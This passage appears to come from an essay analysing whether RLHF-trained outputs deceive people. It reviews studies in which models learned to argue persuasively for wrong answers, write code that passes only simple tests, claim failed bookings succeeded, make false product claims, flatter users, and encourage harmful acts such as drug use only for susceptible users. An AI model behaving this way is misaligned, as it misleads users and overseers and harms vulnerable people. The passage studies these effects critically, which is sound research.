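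The model also does not distinguish raters who are deceived from raters who are simply mistaken. Suppose the rater with the outdated tax guide is certain that it is correct, and a right date is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. She then estimates 10 for the guide's wrong date and 0 for the right one, so a policy of giving the wrong date shows deceptive inflation relative to a policy of giving the right one.

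The user who filed her taxes late was also certain of her date, so by the same scoring she overestimated the answer by 10, compared with the first user's 9. If the first user was deceived and the late filer was not, the size of their errors can't explain the difference.

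## Experiments on whether trained outputs mislead people who gave no training signal

A user who sees what the rater saw and makes the same assumptions will form the same false belief. Researchers can test whether real people share the assumptions that training exploits by training a model on one group's judgments and showing its outputs to another. Wen and colleagues did roughly this in a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. Their results are striking, but a later re-examination found serious faults in how they trained the models.

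### Where the training signals came from

Wen and colleagues ran two experiments on question answering and one on programming. For the first two, they taught Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They then trained it separately against each of two reward models.

One reward model imitated the judgments of people in an earlier study, who had evaluated arguments written by humans or by GPT-4. These people were told to do their best and had no time limit. The other reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompt, read outputs from two models and vote for the better one.

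For programming, the researchers lacked enough human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem. They counted a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it. They chose this reward after a pilot study in which participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with participants' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different participants' judgments. Actual correctness correlated with their judgments at only 0.49.

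None of the participants' judgments changed a model's weights. In the programming experiment, however, the researchers chose the reward because it resembled how such people judge. This made misleading outputs more likely to transfer to new people than if the researchers had chosen the reward without regard to how those people judge.

### Who judged the outputs

Wen and colleagues hired 45people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the researchers kept 35 people after dropping those who did very badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model wrote. They also hired 20 students with Python experience to judge the programs, and kept 10 after removing people who cheated or tested programs carelessly. The remaining participants were probably harder to fool than the people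 who first applied.

Participants had three minutes per question, with the passage available, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own inputs. They didn't know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one, and nobody saw the same question twice. Each experiment used 250 questions or problems.

| Training signal | False positive rate, before and after training | Error rate, before and after training | Change in approval |
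|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluators without a time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Two simple unit tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The error rate is the share of all outputs that participants misjudged in either direction. The share of outputs that were correct barely changed in any of the experiments.

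Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so both models had picked the same wrong one and only their arguments differed. The trained model's higher rate therefore means it argued more convincingly for the same errors.

The error rates suggest that training mainly made wrong outputs more convincing, rather than making all outputs more convincing. Approving one more wrong output adds an error, and approving one more correct output removes one. In the programming experiment, approvals and errors both rose by about 14 per 100 outputs. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all of the net increase in approvals was for wrong programs. On the same assumption, training on Chatbot Arena votes led participants to approve about eight more wrong answers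 and one more correct answer per 100 outputs. Training with the evaluators' reward model led them to approve about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer correct ones.

Error rates rose for most participants, including 71 and 76 percent of those in the two question-answering experiments and nine of the ten students, although with so few students the evidence from them is only just significant (p = 0.049). Participants put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. In the question-answering experiments they used the full three minutes for both models' answers, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

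Participants' comments help explain what convinced them. Both models made up evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or supported the other answer, and its arguments tended to switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, its made-up evidence was more relevant, and its logical mistakes were harder to spot. These features would also impress the hurried reader of the dock-workers answer, since their effect depends on ordinary reading habits and not on how the participants were hired.

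### Training on true correctness

As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for outputs that were actually correct, and showed participants the results for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. How convincing reinforcement learning makes a model's errors therefore depends on what it rewards.

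For question answering, the comparison changes two things at once, because the new reward depended only on which answer the model chose and nothing in training favoured convincing arguments. Participants found the arguments weak and often marked themselves as unsure. Rewarding good arguments too, but only when they defend the right answer, would be more informative. The programming comparison is cleaner, because the model's programs had to pass all the tests for a problem instead of two. Participants then became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts more closely.

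The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier called a probe. Probes work very well on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears. On Wen and colleagues' model, the probe did little better than guessing. This is only weak evidence that the model had no separate plan to mislead anyone, because a probe can also fail when it is built to detect the wrong pattern.

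### Programs that passed tests written afterwards

Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a participant wrote while judging them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests for the problem, compared with 58.3 percent for the starting model's program. Yet the trained model's program passed every test the participant tried, while the starting model's program failed the first one.

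This matters because the participants' tests played no part in training. Training favoured programs that work on the sort of simple input people tend to try, so they also passed tests that participants wrote later. Programs like the earlier leap-year example, which returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year, would have succeeded only on the training tests. That program passes the two tests that selected it, but a new tester who tried 2028 would catch the error.

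Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict people's tests and exploit them, but a simpler explanation is also possible. A program that handles small numbers and fails on large ones will pass most tests with small numbers, whoever writes them. A model could learn to write such programs without predicting anyone's behaviour if its reward didn't depend on how they handle large numbers.

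The experiment gives good evidence of transfer. The programs mislead the students but do not functionally deceive them because, as with the leap-year program, no earlier false belief explains why such programs became common.

The same applies to the programs' layout. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated control flow. Students found them hard to follow and relied on running tests, which the programs passed. The layout helped mislead the students, but it can't have been selected for confusing readers, because the training tests checked only results and would have given a tidy program with the same results the same reward.

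### Judges who are paid to find errors

The participants gave no training signal, but they resemble raters more than ordinary users. They were paid to judge answers to questions somebody else had chosen, under a time limit. They were also looking for errors, and for most of the sample Wen and colleagues had mixed correct and incorrect outputs in roughly equal numbers. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a retraining scheme usually expects the answer to be right and may not look for mistakes, but she may know something about the subject and has more than three minutes. The false positive rate of 65 or 70 percent therefore may not apply to her. The increase in the rate is more likely to apply than the rate itself, though the experiment doesn't test that either.

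Payment also affects what the recorded confidence means. Participants judging answers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the amount depended on how confident they claimed to be:

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Suppose a student thinks a program is 60 percent likely to be correct. Claiming certainty that it is correct earns her $5.80 on average, claiming 75 percent confidence earns $3.20, and choosing "unsure" earns $2. Claiming certainty in whichever verdict seemed more likely always earned the most on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability. The experiment is good evidence of which outputs people would approve, but weaker evidence of how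 strongly they believed those outputs were correct.

### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code and found problems that the paper doesn't mention. They dispute that the original experiments show what happens in ordinary training, but not that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

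In the question-answering experiments, the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could not check the argument against the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut its input to about 480 tokens, while the passages average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent did not. When the researchers repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

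A model in this position can do little to improve its answers, so it can raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively for its guesses. That would explain why approval rose while correctness stayed the same.

The researchers then corrected the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

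To test how much the full passages mattered, the researchers removed them again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. The newer model or the new instructions had already removed it, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

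However, this criterion is stricter than Wen and colleagues' claim requires. An output can become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what happened with the original participants. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so they can't say whether people would find the new model's errors more convincing than before.

Higher accuracy after training doesn't rule out that training selects some outputs for misleading people. The corrected model still gets 28 percent of the questions wrong. Suppose its wrong answers became as convincing as those in the original experiment, so that the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers people accept) rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. In every 100 answers, people would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong answers before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong answers after it. Fewer people would be misled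 overall, but each wrong answer would be more likely to mislead its reader.

Of the three experiments, the criticism is strongest for the one based on Chatbot Arena votes, which the researchers retrained. They didn't retrain the one based on evaluators without a time limit, but they expect it to have the same problem because the same passages were missing. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have favoured dense code, which could also explain why the programs were hard to read. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the re-examination, concedes that its authors would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

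The earlier version also includes a reply from the original team. They say they designed the flaws in the reward models to simulate raters who have no time to check a long article. They note that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still do this. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, because they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

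The reply is partly convincing. A reward model without the passage resembles raters who can't read the whole report in three minutes, as in the dock-workers case. But cutting the passage for the model being trained doesn't simulate any limit on raters. It removes information the model needs to answer correctly, and a developer who noticed this would fix it. The reply also fits badly with the original paper, which describes its setup as standard practice and contrasts it with studies that use deliberately flawed rewards.

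The re-examination undermines the inference from these models to models that developers train with adequate information. But the participants still approved more of the wrong outputs from models trained in this way, although they had supplied no training signal. The result is still evidence that outputs shaped by one judge can mislead another person, though it comes from small models that were several generations old by 2026.

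The question-answering experiments less clearly show selection for *misleading raters*. The evaluators behind the first reward model may have judged most arguments correctly. A reward model that isn't given the passage might learn from those correct judgments to reward consistency and cited evidence, even in arguments for wrong answers. In that case, as with the confident wrong answer, raters' mistakes would not explain why misleading arguments became more common.

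### Approval before and after people learn the outcome

To show that training selects an output because it creates a false belief, researchers would have to correct that belief before the judge gives approval, then see whether training still favours the output. The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues come close to this. They trained one assistant on a simulated customer's immediate approval and another on approval given after the customer knew the outcome. Under the second method, a false claim about a product can still lead to a sale, but it no longer earns approval once the customer finds out.

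The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and assigned half to each assistant. Each participant received a shopping task with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The products' features were hidden, so participants had to ask the assistant, whose replies the researchers had generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

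| Measure | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on approval after the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share with regrets | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product available to her divided by the price she paid, so the best possible purchase has a benefit of 1.

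The first ratings are almost the same, and a difference appears only once people know what they bought, so surveying these customers at the end of the conversation would have revealed no problem. For the assistant trained on immediate approval, the first ratings also did not correlate significantly with how much people benefited.

As in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the people misled had supplied no training signal. They were somewhat closer to ordinary users, since they asked for information and acted on it instead of checking an answer for errors. They were paid $1.10 regardless of their accuracy. But they spent no money of their own, and the researchers set the requirement. Someone who wants an 8K television might check the manufacturer's website before spending $1,000.

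The judge in training was a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulating a customer, so this experiment doesn't show that training exploited a human rater's false belief either. Some evidence suggests, though, that the model responded as people do. In a separate study, 30 participants compared two shopping assistants in each of 10 scenarios. The model chose the same assistant as the majority in all 10, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the agreement supports the idea that a false claim that persuades the simulated customer will persuade a later human customer for the same reason.

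The human study compares two kinds of training, but no participants used the assistant as it was before either one. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on models from the same work, partly fills this gap. It measured how often an assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about that feature across 3,600 scenarios, and a language model classified the claims.

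| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training on immediate approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the researchers asked the models directly about the features, the models' answers had not worsened as much, so ignorance is a poor explanation for most of the new false claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the models less committed to reporting what they knew, rather than confusing them about the products.

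Such a claim is also much less informative after training. The three situations were equally common in the study, so a customer should start with a one-third probability that the assistant's data lists the feature. A claim that the product has the feature raises this probability to 73 percent before training, but only to 39 percent after. On Skyrms's measure, the information the claim carries about the feature falls from about 1.1 bits to 0.2. A customer who knew the assistant's record would nearly ignore the claim, but each person in the human study used an assistant only once and so could not learn its record.

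The figures measure what the assistants claimed, so by themselves they don't show that anyone formed a false belief. Combined with the human study, they suggest that training misled people differently here than in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where participants saw the same errors with better arguments. The shoppers couldn't check a claim about a hidden feature, so a plain falsehood was enough to mislead them, and training on immediate approval produced many more falsehoods. The experiment doesn't show that each falsehood became more convincing.

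On a functional definition, the shopping experiments are better evidence of deception than the question-answering experiments. The two assistants received feedback from the same simulated customer, and the main difference was whether the customer still believed the false claims when choosing. When the customer no longer believed them, training favoured them less. This is good evidence that the false claims became common because they were believed, provided a language model playing a customer can believe things or at least represent them falsely. Someone who denies that it can do either can still accept that the claims misled many of the people who used the first assistant.

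Learning the outcome corrects only the false beliefs that the outcome exposes. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant trained on approval given after the outcome told her that only the $950 model met her requirement, and she bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome didn't reveal that she had paid $180 too much. The human participants' second ratings have the same limitation, because buyers learned whether their product met the requirement but not whether a cheaper one did.

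## Cases in which users themselves supply the training signal

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' human study rated their assistants, but the researchers did not train any model on those ratings. Some developers do train on feedback from ordinary users. OpenAI, for example, has used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers as a reward in training. The users of such a system are also its raters, so the question about later users might seem not to apply.

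### Earlier voters and later readers

Suppose that in the spring, version 1 of a model answers questions about reports, and users who believe its invented figures press thumbs-up. The developers train version 2 on these votes over the summer. In September the hurried reader asks version 2 about the dock workers. Users' votes helped select the type of answer she gets, but she did not select this answer, because all those votes were cast before version 2 existed. If she presses thumbs-up now, she can influence only version 3.

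The user may also have voted in the spring, perhaps on an answer about ferry subsidies. If so, her earlier mistake is one very small reason she is now reading an invented figure. If 20,000 people voted and the developers had lost her vote, version 2 would almost certainly have given her the same answer. The belief she forms in September still doesn't help explain why the model produced that answer, just as it didn't when the raters were paid contractors.

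However, voting does change how users as a group affect the model. Users who vote continue to exert selection on the model, as birds do on the stick insects they hunt. If users start looking up the figures in reports and voting down invented ones, invented figures will become rarer in the next version. The objection that selection has stopped, and that the function of misleading has therefore lapsed, doesn't apply when users vote.

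Voting also weakens the frozen-weights argument, because some users' responses now produce reward. Version 2 itself gains nothing, but if the developers make version 3 by training version 2 further, the gain resembles the kind Searcy and Nowicki count, which appears in an animal's descendants. Only readers who vote contribute to this gain, so it doesn't include anything from a reader who believes the figure and closes the window.

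The user who filed her taxes late presents a new difficulty for functional definitions. The answer "30 April" became common because it was true. After the law changes, users who haven't heard about it still approve the answer, but now because of a false belief. Whether this gives the answer the function of misleading depends on how its approval compares with that of the alternatives. If 90 of 100 users approve "30 April" and 90 of 100 others approve "31 March", the false date has no advantage over the true one. But if 97 approve "30 April" because they are glad of the extra month, the false date gains on the true one because people believe it. From the next version on, a functional definition should then count the answer as deceptive, though the same words were only an error when the law changed.

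### Models that treat susceptible users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved safely in nearly all of their tests before this training. It talked to users played by language models, which also scored its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best-scoring conversations as good examples and the worst-scoring as bad ones, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

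In one set of tasks, users asked the model to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event. The booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. As with the installation log that hides failures, the approval came from a false belief, since the same users were unhappy when they learned the truth.

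In another set, simulated users talked about personal problems. A recovering heroin user, nervous about a food critic's visit to his restaurant, asked whether he could take a small amount to get through the evening, and the trained model called it a great idea. It is less clear here that the reply won approval by creating a false belief. The user wanted encouragement and may have approved of the reply simply because he got it. In that case, any false belief about heroin is a side effect rather than something training selected for.

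At first, all users in these conversations rewarded such encouragement. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they reduced the share of users who did so. They also gave the model a short description of each user, including character traits. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. To illustrate this, the researchers sent the trained model the same message twice, from a man called Mateo who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the description gave him independent traits, but when the description gave him gullible ones, it told him that his staff and family were weak and to blame for his stress.

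Even a few users can matter. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users rate honest advice 8 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other 20 rate honest advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---:|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages the 20 and gives the rest honest advice | 8.02 |

If the model can't tell users apart, it gets better ratings by being honest and the 20 susceptible users do no damage, but if it can, it gets slightly better ratings by treating those 20 differently. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has much more information about its users. In further experiments, in which half of the users were susceptible,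 the researchers found signs that a model can also identify susceptible users by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first message, or by how they respond to its first reply.

These results complicate the earlier claim that selection can't target a particular audience the way a farmer with a scarecrow can. Nobody told the model to exploit gullible people, yet training produced outputs that the model gives only to them, and only their approval made those outputs common. One might conclude that the outputs have the function of misleading gullible users and nobody else.

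Suppose a sceptical woman uses her brother's account, whose stored description says that he trusts experts. The model gives her a false answer in an expert's tone, and for once she believes it. The answer deceives her if she believes it because of its tone. One could call her belief an accident, because such answers spread by misleading people like her brother, but the description only affects when the model produces the answer, which then works on her as it works on him. Similarly, a snake that played dead only for large animals would still fool a small animal whose large shadow triggered the behaviour. If the woman believes the answer only because it matches a rumour she has heard, it is more natural to say that it misleads her.

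A single model can deceive one user and merely mislead another. If Mateo's independent-minded twin gets honest advice that contains a mistake, the twin is misled but not deceived, even though the same weights produce deceptive answers for other people. Deception that affects only some users is also hard to find. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a study with 35 randomly chosen participants has about a 49 percent chance of including none of them. The model that targeted 2 percent of users also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

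Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking tasks this could stop the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested he watch a trailer first. Everything in that reply may be true, but it doesn't tell him about the error. As with the answer that leaves out the retraining scheme's losses, whether this deceives him depends on which of Artiga and Paternotte's definitions one uses and on whether he still assumes the booking system works.

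No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing such models to real users would be costly and could be unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but the descriptions in the illustrated conversations named the relevant traits, and a real user's chat history may give much weaker clues. The experiments are good evidence that training on user feedback can make a model behave differently with different users. They can't show how many people a released model has misled in this way, and the doubt about whether a simulated customer has beliefs applies here too.

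### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

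This is OpenAI's early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company reports no comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the votes. It's plausible that the votes contributed, but we don't know by how much. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

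Neither statement gives evidence of what users believed. Suppose the model tells someone that her mediocre business plan is brilliant. She could press thumbs-up whether she believes it and invests her savings or recognises the flattery and enjoys it anyway. If flattery spread because people enjoyed it without believing it, its function is to please, and a user who believes it is misled but not deceived. To find out why flattery won votes, one could show voters an expert's assessment of their plans and let them vote again, much as Liang and colleagues let customers rate an assistant after the customers learned what they had bought. Flattery should lose many of its votes if it won them by being believed, and fewer if people simply enjoyed it.

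Users also helped to select the finished model. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The test users' feedback did not change the model's weights, so it was not a training signal in the usual sense. But it helps explain why the model reached everyone else, and unlike the votes used in training, it was about the model that OpenAI released.

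If a trait can gain a function just by being kept, users' approval in such a test could give the model's flattery a function. This is weaker evidence of a function than votes on single answers, because the test users approved or rejected the model as a whole and may have liked it for other reasons. Later readers also had some influence over whether the model was kept, although they couldn't change its weights. OpenAI monitored their feedback for two days before deciding to withdraw the update, so they could affect how long the model stayed in use.

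Williams and colleagues also list the chatbot companies Chai Research and Replika among the few publicly known to optimise for forms of user feedback, and they describe Chai's training as maximising engagement. When continued use is the signal, people contribute without pressing a button, so many more users help to shape the next version. But people keep talking to a chatbot for many reasons, including boredom and loneliness, which makes it even harder to show that training favoured outputs because they gave users false beliefs.

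### Whose conversations developers may train on

Most large developers reserve the right to train on consumers' conversations but exclude business customers' conversations by default. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok use consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and that Meta gives users in the United States no way to opt out.

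| Developer | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default |
| Anthropic | May train on chats if the user's settings allow it | No training by default |
| Google | May train on Gemini chats unless the user opts out | No training outside the customer's own domain without permission |

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends the exclusion to schools, healthcare customers and developers who use its models through their own software. Google's promise covers Workspace, its office software. Consumers can also exclude single conversations, for example by using ChatGPT's temporary chats or, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Claude's incognito chats. Google used to make people turn off their chat history to refuse training, but UA.News' *Google introduces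 separate chat history and AI training settings* reports that it has begun to separate the two choices.

Rating an answer can make a conversation available for training even when the user's chats are otherwise excluded. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that if someone who has opted out rates an answer, the company may still train on the entire conversation. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones* (2026) describes a similar exception for feedback on Gemini. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows training on business customers' chats that users report through the thumbs buttons, although an organisation can disable these buttons. The exclusions are therefore weakest for users who rate answers, and their approval is also the easiest to turn into a reward for training.

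These policies state what developers may do. Even if a developer trains on a user's conversations, the user is not necessarily a rater, because the training need not reward what the user liked. The developer could take only the user's question and have paid raters judge new answers to it, much as OpenAI used customers' prompts for InstructGPT.

Suppose two people read the dock-workers answer from the same model and believe the 23 percent figure. One uses a personal account and presses thumbs-up, and the developers reward the answer for it. The other uses a work account on which her employer has disabled the feedback buttons. If deception requires an actual gain from the receiver's response, the answer misleads both readers but deceives only the first.

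So a definition can separate the two groups, but it does so by their account settings. It would also count the late filer as deceived if she pressed thumbs-up before she was fined. Companies also change their terms. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes how Anthropic moved consumers from an opt-in system for training to an opt-out one. Under the benefit condition, such a change could make misleading answers count as deceptive even though the answers, and how people understood them, stayed the same.

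A defender of the condition can reply that the reader at home helps keep misleading answers in circulation, while the reader at the office doesn't. That is correct, and a developer who wants to know which false beliefs feed back into training should look at the included group. But this difference matters for the next model, and the office reader may still put the same misleading figure in a memo and be just as embarrassed by it.

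Functional definitions treat a home user and an office worker alike if both believe a false figure for the same reason, but they can separate readers whose habits differ. For example, if home users tend to reward answers that agree with them, training on their votes may produce errors that exploit a wish for agreement. An office worker who reads only for the numbers won't fall for these errors, but a colleague who likes being agreed with will be deceived as easily as a home user. Office workers who notice false answers usually can't make them rarer, because their votes aren't used in training.

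### What people call deception

Ordinary speakers may be able to say which of these readers is deceived. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States about deceptive answers from ChatGPT. They use media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for cases in which a technology exploits people's mental habits and leaves them with false beliefs, although the machine has no aim of its own.

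The 220 participants could select more than one type of deceptive answer that they had encountered. Oversimplified answers were the most common choice, selected by 118 people. Outdated information came second, at 47 percent in the paper's chart but 42 percent in its text, followed by factual inaccuracies (87 people), misleading implications (59) and fabricated stories (36). Taken at face value, these responses suggest that many people would call the late filer's answer deceptive, and would apply the word even to answers that are true but too simple.

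But the researchers chose these categories in advance and presented them as forms of deception. Someone who ticks "outdated information" may mean only that ChatGPT once gave her an old answer. The researchers also accepted only people who reported receiving deceptive answers, so the survey can't show what share of users would call any answer deceptive.

About half of the participants held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading outputs, while 21 percent blamed ChatGPT itself and 10 percent blamed its users. Zhan and colleagues then interviewed 12 of the participants in early 2024. Nine stressed that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it isn't conscious. One said: "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." People who report deception in a survey may therefore not call it deception when they can explain themselves, or they may accept, as biologists do, that deception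 needs no intention.

A more useful survey would keep the user's false belief the same and vary why the model causes it. Some participants would read that a model gives an invented figure because earlier readers believed and approved such figures. Others would read that it gives an old deadline because the law has changed. If people called only the first deceptive, ordinary usage would be closer to the functional definitions than the answers to Zhan and colleagues' questions suggest. Even that result would only show how people use the word. Biologists call a stick insect's shape deceptive because doing so helps explain why the insect has that shape, and they would have no reason to stop if most people disagreed.
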